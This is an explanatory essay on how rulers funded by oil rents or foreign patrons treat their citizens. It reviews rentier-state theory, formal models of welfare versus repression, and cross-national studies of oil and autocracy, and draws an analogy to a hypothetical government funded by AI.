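# How rulers funded by oil or foreign patrons treat their people, and what this says about rule funded by AI

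## Rentier states and the comparison with AI-funded rule

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from abroad, usually by selling oil, gas or minerals or by taking money from foreign governments, so it has little need to tax its own people. Kuwait is the standard example. Political scientists have studied such states since the 1970s, at first mainly in the Middle East, because they show how rulers treat people whose taxes they don't need. In 2025, some writers on artificial intelligence used these cases to argue that a government that drew its income from AI systems might end up in a similar position, or a more extreme one.

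### Where the terms come from

Rent, in economics, is income above the cost of production. If a hypothetical barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to find, pump and ship and sells for 70, the remaining 60 dollars are rent, which goes to whoever controls the well. Adam Smith noticed that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from them. An oil ruler's income can therefore double in a year even if nobody in the country works harder. Scholars of the Middle East use a narrower definition. The Belfer Center (2026), a research center at Harvard, lists three conditions: the income comes from outside, takes little work to generate, and goes mainly to the government.

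Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European states that lent money abroad, and Lenin made it a term of abuse for capitalism in decay. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the present meaning to the economist Hossein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 chapter on Iran applied the term to countries that regularly receive substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments.

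In 1987 the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi and the political economist Giacomo Luciani published the volume that made the term "rentier state" common. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) defined such a state by four features. Rent has to predominate, since every economy contains some. It has to come from abroad, because a country that lives off foreign buyers can manage without much of a productive economy, whereas landlords who live off domestic tenants still need the tenants to produce something. Only a few people earn the rent, and everyone else distributes or spends it. Finally, the government is the rent's main recipient. Luciani's companion chapter distinguished production states, which live by taxing the domestic economy and so have a reason to make it grow, from allocation states, which bring money in from abroad and hand it out.

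A country that lives on tourism is not a rentier state in Beblawi's sense, because most of its people work for the money. Ross points out that a coffee exporter is not one either, because farming takes many workers and the proceeds go mostly to private sellers. Income from copper, diamonds, foreign aid, Suez Canal tolls and pipeline fees can qualify. Because aid counts, the theory also covers rulers whom a patron, meaning a foreign government, funds or arms. Beblawi remarked that a poor and remote country like Somalia would hardly have received Russian and American aid in turn without its strategic position.

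The resource curse is a broader and more disputed idea. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, uses the term for the harm that natural-resource wealth does to a country's economy, society or politics, and traces it in print to the geographer Richard Auty in 1993. Hundreds of studies report some such harm, while a handful conclude that it is an illusion. Researchers who accept that the harm is real still disagree about how it comes about. Pobedonostsev, in *The pitfalls of rent-seeking*, treats the curse as a set of separate hypotheses about outcomes such as growth, corruption, war and dictatorship. That is the safer way to use the term, because evidence that oil prolongs dictatorships doesn't show that it also lowers school enrollment.

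Pobedonostsev also objects that the whole literature assumes oil money flows into the treasury by itself, when in fact governments have to collect it. The Russian state turned about 24 percent of the country's resource rent into budget revenue in 2000 and 78 percent in 2014. Venezuela nationalized its oil too, yet from 1998 to 2014 its budget never received more than about a fifth of the rent. Part of the reason is that where institutions are weak, a ruler can keep oil money in informal funds and spend it without scrutiny, so an official budget may understate how much rent the ruler controls.

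### How much revenue comes from oil

Kuwait, where the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024, has the clearest recent figures. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates that government revenue equalled 77.6 percent of GDP in 2025 and that oil supplied 70.9 of those points, or about 91 percent of the total. The oil figure includes returns on Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, which invests past oil income and held assets worth about 640 percent of GDP at the end of 2025. Other measures put oil's share lower, at 87.8 percent for the 2024/25 fiscal year in Oxford Business Group's *Resilient model* and about 79 percent in The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit* (2026). By any of these measures, the Kuwaiti state gets most of its revenue from sources other than its citizens' taxes. The IMF was still urging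 it to introduce a 5 percent value-added tax.

For the other Gulf monarchies, the available figures for oil's share of revenue are older. Beblawi put it at more than 90 percent of budget revenue across the Arab oil states of the 1980s, and Ross noted that Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Oman, Qatar and Libya had all at times drawn more than half of their revenue from oil. Some of these countries have since built up other industries, and the Emirati scholar Abdulkhaleq Abdulla now calls the Gulf economies "post-oil and post-rentier". The Belfer Center disagrees, and the evidence from Kuwait, at least, supports its view.

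Rent replaces a ruler's dependence on taxpayers with dependence on buyers, shipping lanes and foreign protectors. Kuwait, for example, has no pipeline around the Strait of Hormuz, and by August 2026 the war between the United States and Iran had cut off most of its exports for months, as Hürriyet Daily News' *'No substitute': Kuwait's future tied to Hormuz Strait fate* reported.

Norway is the usual counterexample, but an awkward one, because it has a great deal of oil and is still not a rentier state in the sense that matters here. Its government received about 702 billion kroner from petroleum in 2024, according to Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues*. That is between a fifth and a quarter of total government revenue, which the IMF forecast at about 3,120 billion in figures reproduced in CEIC's *Norway Forecast*. The petroleum money goes into a state pension fund, and the budget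 may draw on the fund without touching its capital. The state still taxes Norwegians heavily. Taxes and social contributions outside the petroleum sector came to just over 40 percent of mainland GDP in 2025, according to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*. Norway was also a democracy with a working tax system before the first oil came ashore in the 1970s. Its record shows what such a country can do with a windfall, but is much weaker evidence about a ruler who has never had to ask anyone for money.

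### Four ways a ruler can need people

A ruler can need people to pay taxes, to work, to serve as soldiers and officials, and not to revolt. In most countries these needs overlap so much that nobody has reason to separate them. Oil separates them because it removes most of the need for taxpayers and workers but little of the need for soldiers, officials and a population that doesn't revolt.

Taxpayers matter least of all to a ruler funded by oil. Beblawi called the budget of an oil state "a one-sided document", a program of spending with almost no taxation. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that demands for representation grew out of the crown's attempts to raise taxes. On this account, a ruler who sells oil can avoid provoking such demands by leaving people untaxed.

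Oil reduces a ruler's need for workers almost as much. By Beblawi's figures, no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labor force in the Arab oil states of the 1980s produced and distributed the oil, which added 60 to 80 percent to GDP. Building sites and hospitals still needed staff, but Gulf states could hire foreigners, whom Beblawi described as part of the labor force but not of the society. A small workforce can still have power over a ruler. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, they cut deeply into the shah's revenue.

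A ruler with oil money still needs soldiers and officials, but can hire more of them. Ross cites Iran before 1979, where much of the oil wealth went to the military, and the Republic of Congo in the 1990s, where a surge in revenue paid for a bigger army and a special presidential guard. The shah still fell in February 1979, after the army he had equipped with oil money declared itself neutral instead of defending him.

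But a large payroll is poor evidence that a ruler needs the work of the people on it. The Kuwaiti state employs nearly all Kuwaitis, according to the IMF, and Beblawi observed that Gulf civil servants usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Many of these jobs look more like a way of handing out oil money, and they serve the ruler's remaining need for a population that does not revolt.

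Oil may even increase that need, since whoever takes the capital also takes the rents. A ruler can meet it with money or with force. In the early 1950s, Kuwait's Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim used money. The state bought land from notable families at prices that had little to do with market value, to give them a stake in the new order, and the practice of sharing oil income later grew into a welfare state. The state found it hard to limit its payments to the needy. After Kuwait's Souk al-Manakh stock market collapsed in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, including anyone owed up to 6.75 million dollars.

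### Three ways oil might shape a government

Ross (2001) grouped the existing explanations for the link between oil and authoritarian rule into three effects, and most later work has kept his names for them. In the rentier effect, governments use oil money to keep taxes low, pay for patronage and stop independent groups from forming, so fewer people press for a say. In the repression effect, oil money pays for larger security forces, which governments can use to block the demands people do make. In the modernization effect, oil-based growth fails to bring the rising education and specialized work that elsewhere make people better able to organize and bargain.

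Ross thought any mixture of the three effects could operate in one country. Taxes are low because the ruler no longer needs taxpayers. Patronage and repression are alternative ways to keep a population quiet, and repression requires soldiers who obey. The modernization effect begins when workers are no longer needed, and nobody has to plan it. People can remain unskilled and powerless without the ruler ever deciding to keep them that way, because the economy gives them little reason to change.

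The tax argument is open to doubt. John Waterbury, a political scientist whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes had set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but these had not turned into pressure for democracy. If Waterbury is right, a Gulf ruler who abolishes taxes removes a cause of rebellion but does not hold back democracy, because the taxes would not have created pressure for it.

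### Why writers on AI turned to oil states

AI-funded rule means government that gets its income, and perhaps its administration and security forces, from AI systems instead of people. No country has it yet. Writers who worry that such a government would neglect its people have looked to oil states, which offer decades of evidence on governments that could fund themselves with little tax or labor from their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their version of this worry the intelligence curse, after the resource curse. The related argument about gradual disempowerment is that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. The analogy with oil is weakest for soldiers and officials, because oil states still need people to do those jobs and AI might replace them.

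The oil literature contains two opposite predictions about how such a government would treat its people. The first is that it would neglect them. Schools and clinics produce healthier and more skilled workers, who then produce more to tax, but a ruler who wants neither the work nor the tax gains nothing from the expense. Educated people are also better at organizing against the government. The second prediction is that it would provide mass welfare. Where rents are large and citizens few, sharing the rents costs a ruler little and does much to keep citizens quiet. Beblawi described something close to this in the Gulf of the 1980s, where governments provided health care, education and social security free or very cheaply, at a standard that was usually adequate and sometimes excellent.

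Equatorial Guinea fits the prediction of neglect and Oman fits the prediction of mass welfare, so a single case cannot show which is the rule. If neglect is the rule, health and schooling in oil autocracies should be worse than their income would predict, and more money should do little to close the gap. If mass welfare is the rule, services should improve as rents grow, even where nobody can vote the ruler out. The ruler's reasons for providing services matter as much as the amount provided. A ruler funded by oil still needs soldiers, who have families, and can still be overthrown by crowds. If he builds hospitals for those reasons, he might stop if machines took over the soldiers' work. A ruler who builds them out of religious duty, family tradition or pride would not have that reason to stop.

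## What a ruler gains from spending on people or repressing them

Economists and political scientists have built formal models to work out when a selfish ruler would do better to pay for clinics or for police. This ruler wants above all to stay in office and, after that, to have as much money as possible to spend as he likes. He might spend on people to increase the income he can tax or to lower his risk of being overthrown.

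### When spending on people pays

A simple rule shows how the two reasons combine. It is only an illustration and comes from none of the published models. A selfish ruler spends another dollar on people if

extra tax revenue + (value of office × fall in the risk of overthrow) > 1 dollar

The value of office is everything the ruler would lose if overthrown, measured in dollars. Most of this is future income, though he may also lose his freedom or his life.

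Suppose a dollar of schooling eventually adds $4 to people's taxable income. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the ruler gets back $1.20, so schooling pays for itself even if he faces no threat of revolt. At 5 percent, he gets back 20 cents and loses 80. The schooling does the country as much good in both cases, but the ruler doesn't recover its cost if the tax rate is below 25 percent.

The second gain can be much larger. If office is worth 10 billion dollars to a ruler, a welfare program that cuts his risk of overthrow from 10 percent to 8 is worth 200 million to him. He would pay 100 million for it even if it brought in no tax. If office were worth only 2 billion, the same fall in risk would be worth 40 million, and he would need some other reason to spend the money.

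Oil therefore has opposing effects on a ruler's incentives. It lets him keep taxes low, so he gains less from a productive population. It also makes his office more valuable, so he gains more from a quiet population. The table below compares two invented rulers who each spend 100 million dollars on schooling. The tax-funded ruler taxes income at 30 percent and holds an office worth 2 billion dollars. The oil-funded ruler taxes income at 5 percent and holds an office worth 10 billion dollars.

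| What schooling does to the risk of overthrow | Return to the tax-funded ruler | Return to the oil-funded ruler |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | $120 million | $20 million |
| Lowers it by two points | $160 million | $220 million |
| Raises it by one point | $100 million | −$80 million |

The tax-funded ruler at least recovers what he spends in every case. The oil-funded ruler has more reason than the tax-funded ruler to build schools if they calm people, and far less reason if they don't. On these numbers, two oil-funded rulers with the same income and selfish motives could treat their people very differently because only one faced a threat that services could reduce.

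Schooling might raise the risk because educated people find it easier to organize. But *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) cites recent research on governments that used schools to teach political compliance, so the risk depends partly on what the schools teach. Clinics carry less risk, so a ruler who followed the rule would rather pay for vaccinations than for universities.

Money similarly both helps people pay for a rebellion and gives them more to lose in one. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, use this idea to explain how oil rulers treat private business. In countries with a moderate amount of oil per person, such as Iraq and Algeria, they expect rulers to hold business back, because extra private income would do more to finance a revolt than to discourage one. In the small Gulf monarchies, citizens already receive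 so much that few would risk losing it in a revolt, so rulers can let business grow. They also expect rulers with little oil to support business, so support follows a U shape as oil per person rises. They acknowledge that they chose their equations to produce this result, so the model shows only that the explanation is coherent. It is still useful to compare rents per person, since 10 billion dollars a year comes to about 33,000 dollars each for 300,000 citizens but only 250 dollars each for 40 million.

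### Winning coalitions and free resources

A ruler needs some people much more than others, but the rule treats the population as a single group. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in 2003, starts from this difference in how much the ruler needs people. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and might one day be among the leader's supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in office. Where voters elect a president directly, the selectorate is roughly all adults and the winning coalition is half of them. In a military government, the winning coalition may be a small group of officers.

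A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which go only to its members, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. The coalition's size determines which kind wins more support for the same money. If the ruler splits 100 million dollars among 1,000 officers, each gets 100,000 dollars, and few would prefer a new public hospital. If the ruler splits it among 10 million voters, each gets 10 dollars, and the hospital is likely to win more support. An autocrat with a small coalition therefore has little reason to provide public goods, even in a country without oil.

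Small coalitions are also cheap to keep loyal. A rival can offer the officers more money today, but he can't credibly promise to keep them on once he has won, because he may prefer his own friends. If the coalition has 1,000 places and a million people could fill them, the theory's assumptions give an officer who defects a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting place under the new ruler. Because his supporters fear being left out, the present ruler can pay them less and keep the difference.

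A ruler would do even better with fewer supporters to pay. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in July 1979 and six days later called the leading figures of the government to a filmed meeting. He announced the names of 68 supposed plotters, who had to leave the room one by one, and the officials who remained cheered. His government later executed 22 of the 68.

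Selectorate theory originally dealt with rivals inside the system. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added the threat of a mass revolt, together with a source of income that doesn't depend on the population. The ruler's budget in their model is, with the letter for the tax rate changed:

R + N × t × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

The left side is revenue. R is free resources, income such as oil rents or foreign aid that arrives whether or not citizens work. N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the amount of public goods, g. The right side is spending, where p is the price of public goods, W is the size of the winning coalition, and z is the private reward to each member. The ruler keeps whatever is left. If he cuts public goods, people produce less and his tax revenue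 falls, but R stays the same.

In this model, public goods make people more satisfied with the government, but some of them, such as a free press, also make it easier to organize against it. People with very few public goods are unhappy but can't coordinate, while people with many have little to rebel about. Revolt threatens the ruler between these extremes, where people can organize and still have reasons to do so. In the paper's numerical example, this range covers winning coalitions of 39 to 662 people.

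A ruler in the dangerous range can escape it by providing either more public goods or fewer. Providing more raises output and calms people, but it also makes future protesters better able to organize. Supporters become less loyal too, since they would still have public goods under any ruler. Providing fewer reduces tax revenue, and the ruler has to compensate his supporters with extra private rewards, which he can afford only if there are few of them. In the example, the ruler prefers to cut public goods when the coalition is smaller than 494 and to expand them when it is larger.

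Free resources make cutting public goods more attractive because the ruler depends less on the output that the cuts destroy. They also make people more eager to revolt. Citizens get little of the oil money when the ruler relies on a small coalition, but they would get much more under a government that had to please half the population. A ruler with more oil must then cut public goods further to prevent a revolt.

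It is less clear which public goods he would cut, because the model contains a single public good that both raises productivity and helps rebels, and no actual service does both equally. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's companion paper, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, uses the term "coordination goods" for those that do most to help people organize, such as press freedom, open government and the right to assemble. The 2008 paper excludes public health from its main test for this reason. Its index combines civil liberties, radios per person, the number of general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. Where unrest was rising and the winning coalition was smallest, additional oil or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years.

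That result concerns political freedom, and a country could score worse on every part of the index while its hospitals improved. The prediction that oil rulers will neglect health rests mainly on the loss of the tax motive, and the index provides no evidence for that loss.

Oil may also lower a ruler's risk of overthrow, leaving less risk for welfare spending to reduce. In the companion paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that additional non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP cut a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office by about half, and that additional oil exports of the same size cut it by about a fifth. However, the estimates for oil and aid became statistically insignificant when both were in the same model. If a ruler's risk of overthrow is already only 1 percent, welfare spending can reduce it by at most one percentage point.

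### Buying off one group at a time

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) explains how rulers who plunder everybody stay in power even though everybody would gain from their fall. Its main examples are Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic. In the paper's model, two groups have to act together to depose the ruler. If one group proposes deposing him, he can impose a punishing tax on it and use the money to buy the other's loyalty. Each group can foresee this, so neither makes the proposal, and the ruler goes on taking from both.

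Suppose that farmers and traders would each gain 50 million dollars from removing the ruler. To keep the traders on his side, he has to offer them more than that. If he can take only 30 million from the farmers to fund the offer, the two groups overthrow him. With another 100 million from oil or a foreign patron, he can easily offer the traders enough. He may never have to, because farmers who know about the 100 million won't ask the traders to join a revolt.

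This makes security much cheaper than under the spending rule, where the ruler has to pay for clinics to reduce his risk. Here he only needs to have the money available, and he can spend it on palaces in any year when nobody challenges him. Acemoglu and his colleagues conclude that kleptocracy, or rule by theft, is more likely where rulers have natural-resource rents or foreign aid and where people's work is not very productive. Productive groups lose more to a thieving ruler, so they cost more to buy off.

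The strategy works only if the ruler can tell who started the challenge and can make the others a separate offer. It should work better against a handful of regional bosses or business families than against a movement whose members share a grievance and recruit people faster than the ruler can pay them. Against such a movement, services for the whole population may be the only bribe that reaches enough people.

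### What repression costs

Repression reduces tax revenue because people who are imprisoned or killed stop paying taxes. If a ruler imprisons 10,000 people who would each have earned 20,000 dollars a year, the economy loses 200 million dollars a year. The ruler loses 60 million of that at a tax rate of 30 percent and 10 million at 5 percent. A ruler who depends on taxes may lose more, because people who fear the government have more reason to hide their income from it. A ruler who depends on oil can ignore most of the loss unless the prisoners are oil workers.

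*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) applies similar reasoning to mass killing. In its model, mass killing is most likely where resource rents are large, the population is polarized, institutions constrain how the rents are shared, and labor is unproductive. A group in power that kills its rivals has fewer people to share the rents with, and it loses little if their work was worth little to it.

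*Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, 2018) presents a model in which oil increases repression by making control of the state more valuable. This gives the population more reason to revolt, and the ruler responds by spending more on security. Unlike the usual explanation for why oil would increase repression, this one does not involve lost tax.

In the model, the ruler divides the country's wealth between security forces, payments to an elite and himself. The people then decide whether to revolt and how hard to fight. In the simplest version, a ruler who wants to deter revolt completely must spend a fixed share, k/(1 + k), of what remains after paying the elite on security forces. Here k rises with people's ability to organize and with the proportion of the country's wealth that would survive the fighting. If k is 0.25, the ruler spends a fifth of the remainder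 on security, which is 200 million dollars if he has 1 billion left and 2 billion if he has 10 billion.

The elite fares better. Each member costs the ruler money, but a larger elite makes the rest of the population less able to organize. As the country grows richer, the ruler needs that help more, so he purges the elite less often and represses ordinary people more. In selectorate theory, by contrast, a ruler with plentiful free resources has a strong incentive to shrink his coalition.

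If rulers hold back from repression because it would lose them tax, an oil ruler who came to depend on income tax should become gentler. If they repress because holding power is worth so much, a new tax would change little. But in Bove and colleagues' model, the ruler can't co-opt the general population, meaning use money, jobs or services to keep them loyal or quiet. Ordinary people can revolt or get nothing, so the model can't show whether the ruler would have done better to offer them clinics.

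Repression also has drawbacks that oil doesn't remove. Bove and colleagues note that it leaves the causes of unrest in place, can strengthen the opposition and may bring foreign sanctions. Repression requires armed men who can turn on the ruler. Bove and colleagues cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which coups brought down 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

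That figure helps the case for neglect, because public clinics win a general's support only indirectly. If 100 million dollars in payments to officers would cut the risk of overthrow by three percentage points and the same amount of welfare would cut it by two, a ruler with only 100 million should pay the officers. A ruler with 200 million might do both. This is central to Eibl and Hertog's explanation of why some oil states are generous. Rents let a threatened ruler pay for both security and welfare, while a ruler without them would have to choose between the two or tax the elite whose support he needs. They argue that a ruler who faces no such threat will usually keep the money.

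### What the models leave out

The rulers in these models don't care about the people they govern, so the models leave out motives such as religious duty and pride. Such motives are hard to identify from behavior alone, since a ruler may build a hospital out of either fear or kindness.

The calculation also assumes that the ruler knows how much a program will reduce his risk. Nobody can tell him precisely, and researchers have trouble measuring the risk even afterward. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated it from changes in the number of riots, strikes, demonstrations, assassination attempts and revolutions over the previous five years, and called their measure primitive. Rulers try to deal with threats before they become visible, so the cases in which welfare worked best may be recorded as having had no threat.

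A ruler may want a health service and have the money for it, but have no trained nurses or competent officials to run it. Gulf rulers could hire nurses and officials from abroad, which weakened one of the usual reasons for educating citizens.

A child who starts school this year will pay little tax for a decade or more, so a ruler who expects to fall within five years gains almost no tax revenue from educating that child, whatever the tax rate. Cammett and colleagues describe an older argument that oil makes rulers feel secure enough to wait for returns on their investments. Oil could then reduce the ruler's share of the return while making him more willing to wait for it.

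Finally, the spending rule treats each dollar as a new decision, although welfare is hard to take away once people have it. Eibl and Hertog point out that cutting an established program gives opponents a cause to organize around. A country may still have free clinics decades after the threat that led its ruler to open them has passed.

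## Whether oil money keeps autocrats in power and citizens quiet

If oil money lets rulers buy loyalty and pay soldiers, autocrats who have it should last longer than those who don't, and their countries should become democratic less often. Political scientists have tested this with data from more than a hundred countries, and most published studies report that oil helps autocrats stay in power. Researchers disagree about whether it does so outside the Gulf, and about whether it protects a ruler from his citizens or from his rivals.

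### The first estimate

Ross's 2001 article was the first prominent statistical test of the idea. He gave each of 113 countries a democracy score from 0 to 10 for the years 1971 to 1997. He related the score to the country's circumstances five years earlier, including its fuel exports as a share of GDP, its income per person and its earlier score. Each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. Fuel exports came to about 45 percent of GDP in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in the 1990s, so the estimate implies that oil lowered each country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not.

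Some of Ross's own checks weaken the result. When he controlled for whether a country was one of the seven on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent but remained statistically significant. When he compared each country only with its own past, the effect was no longer significant. His evidence therefore came mainly from differences between countries, and oil countries may differ from others in many ways that have nothing to do with oil.

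### Comparing oil states with the wrong countries

Ross held income constant because richer countries tend to be more democratic. But oil raises income, so this adjustment can match an oil country with countries it would not have resembled without oil. The table shows a hypothetical example.

| | Income per person | Democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A country before it finds oil | $2,000 | 3 |
| The same country with oil | $10,000 | 3 |
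| Countries without oil at the same income | $10,000 | 7 |

A regression that holds income constant compares the country with others that earn $10,000, so it estimates that oil lowers the country's democracy score by 4 points. That gap helps show whether oil wealth brings as much democracy as wealth from factories and offices. But to learn whether oil makes a ruler safer, we should compare the country with itself before the discovery, which shows no change in how autocratic the government is.

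The regression can still give the right answer if the researcher adds back the gain in democracy that the extra income should have produced, which is 4 points in this case. Ross made this correction for an imaginary country of 20 million people that begins to export 10 billion dollars of oil a year. If income per person was 1,720 dollars beforehand, the oil lowers the country's predicted democracy score by about 0.78 points and the higher income raises it by about 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54. The net loss is 0.93 points if income per person started at 800 dollars and only 0.16 if it started at 8,000. The correction makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it, and the effect is largest in poor countries.

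Measuring oil as a share of GDP creates a different problem. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil. One also produces $90 billion from farms and factories, while war and theft have left the other with only $10 billion besides the oil. Oil exports equal 10 percent of GDP in the first country and 50 percent in the second. If the second country is also more autocratic, the effects of war and theft will show up in a regression as effects of oil. Weak states may depend on oil because they failed to develop other industries.

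Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, avoid this by measuring the value of oil and gas produced per person, which doesn't rise when the rest of the economy collapses. Even that measure is biased, because rich democracies invest more in extracting their oil and gas. Good government can therefore raise production, which makes oil look better for democracy than it is.

### Two centuries of records

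Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that lasting differences between countries had misled earlier researchers, because something in a country's history might make it both autocratic and reliant on oil. So they followed each country over a long period, with some of the data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in 8 of the 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. It rose in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a larger analysis of 163 countries up to 2006, oil income went with slightly more democracy, and they concluded that there was no resource curse.

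Andersen and Ross used the same data to argue that the answer depends on the period, because oil money could hardly help rulers stay in power before they received it. In 1949 only four countries produced at least 100 dollars of oil per person (in 2007 dollars), compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a few large international companies also kept most of the rents from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalized the oil or forced new contracts on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

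The records fit this account. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70 percent a year for countries without much oil and 1.56 percent for producers. At those rates, an autocracy without much oil would have had about a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic over the 22 years, and an oil producer about a 29 percent chance.

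Andersen and Ross also objected that the study of 53 countries had no control group. Suppose the average democracy score of oil countries rises from 30 to 40 out of 100, while that of other countries rises from 30 to 60. Comparing the oil countries only with their own past would make oil look harmless, even though they gained only a third as much as the others. Something like this happened after the late 1970s, when both groups became more democratic but the countries without oil moved further and faster.

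The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends on when oil is assumed to have started to matter. Andersen and Ross estimated that an extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They also estimated that oil explains about 4.5 percent of the changes in democracy scores within autocratic oil producers after 1984. They lacked reliable nationalization dates for each country, and they acknowledge that they can't prove the new revenue helped these governments resist the democratic wave of the 1980s and 1990s.

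Still, their reply is more convincing than the original challenge on the point that matters most for rulers who control their own rents. Such rulers were rare for most of the two centuries the data cover.

### Rivals or citizens

An autocracy can give way to democracy or to another autocracy, so a study that counts only democratic transitions misses the cases where one autocracy replaces another. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes 2015) examined the two outcomes separately. After accounting for lasting differences between the governments it compared, it found that oil made autocracies more durable by lowering the risk that a rival autocratic group would oust them, but did not make democratization less likely. Dictatorships with more oil income also spent more on their armed forces, which may have deterred coups.

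If this is right, paying officers protects oil rulers more than clinics and subsidies do, which would favor the prediction of neglect. But the category covers any ouster that leads to a new autocracy, not only palace coups. In the Iranian revolution of 1979, for example, a mass uprising replaced the shah with another undemocratic government. An oil ruler who bought off a movement like that would also have reduced the risk of a new autocracy, so the result can't show whether the money went to officers or to the public.

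It also doesn't fit well with the gap in democratic transitions that Andersen and Ross found after 1980. Traits that oil countries had all along may explain some of that gap.

### States that oil helped create

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the evidence for a link between oil and autocracy comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think even this evidence is misleading, because it leaves out small monarchies that did not survive to become countries.

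Oil can seem to produce autocracy if it helps small autocracies survive as separate states. If there were ten small sheikhdoms, all autocracies, and the five with oil became independent while larger neighbors absorbed the other five, a researcher using a list of today's countries would find five small autocracies with oil and none without it. Oil would seem to produce autocracy, even though all ten sheikhdoms were autocracies with or without it. When Smith and Waldner correct for this kind of survivorship, they no longer find a resource curse. *Colonial origins of the resource curse*, a study of Brunei, likewise looks for the roots of that country's oil-funded autocracy in the colonial period, when its separate statehood took shape.

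Even if this argument is right, a ruling family that would have lost its territory without oil is still in power because of oil. But oil kept the family in power by giving it a state of its own to rule, rather than by funding payments to keep citizens quiet. A ruler who finds oil today in an established country can't benefit in the same way.

Outside the Gulf the record is mixed. Smith and Waldner report that Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, while most of Africa's made some progress and then stalled. In Southeast Asia some producers democratized and others stayed firmly autocratic. Indonesia and Mexico, both oil-rich dictatorships, became democracies around 2000. Smith and Waldner suspect that oil may even help new democracies last in some places. They attribute the differences among countries to the institutions and alliances through which autocrats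 governed.

Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, goes further and doubts that an average effect is worth looking for. If oil money steadies ten governments and helps bring down ten others, the average effect is zero, though oil mattered in all twenty. He prefers careful studies of single countries, but one country offers many possible causes and few ways to rule any of them out. Still, he is right that hardly anyone defends a uniform effect anymore, and such an effect could not explain why Oman and Equatorial Guinea turned out so differently.

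### When the money ran short

If oil money keeps people quiet, they should become restless when it runs out. The price of oil fell from almost 37 dollars a barrel in 1980 to less than 20 after 1985. In *Pathways to instability*, Vlaskamp (2025) examined 29 oil-rich countries over the decade, country by country, and judged that the lost revenue had contributed to violent protests, coups or sudden political change in 11 of them.

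All 11 countries that became unstable because of oil were among the 18 where oil was a large part of the economy but brought in less than about 2,000 dollars per person. None of the 11 countries outside that group, which included Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman, became unstable because of oil. A government with large reserves can keep paying for soldiers, officials and subsidies through several bad years, while one that has borrowed against future oil sales has to cut this spending at once.

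Seven of the 18 poorer producers stayed calm, or had unrest that Vlaskamp traced to other causes. Those that became unstable usually also had politics based on favors to supporters, relatively broad public services, or a good deal of political freedom. Cameroon and the Republic of the Congo had paid for loyalty with government jobs, and Algeria had paid for social programs, but both methods failed when the money stopped.

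Rulers did give citizens some political voice in these crises. In Algeria, protests over economic conditions turned into demands for political change, and the government allowed competing parties after 1988. An Islamist party then won so many votes that the army halted the elections in January 1992, and a civil war followed. Cameroon and Congo held competitive elections in the early 1990s. Paul Biya narrowly won in Cameroon, while Denis Sassou-Nguesso lost in Congo but regained power after a civil war. Both men were still president in early 2025. Mexico's ruling party, by contrast, lost its first state government in 1989 and the presidency in 2000.

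Vlaskamp's division of countries into types is somewhat suspect. He placed his cutoff for favor-based politics at a gap in the data, partly because four of the five countries above it had become unstable, so the category was bound to fit fairly well. His method permits such adjustments, but they make the result a weaker test. The contrast between producers with high and low oil income per person is more reliable, though it too depends on his judgment of which unrest was due to oil. He did not count the Saudi protests of the 1980s or Kuwait's political troubles.

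### From taxes to demands

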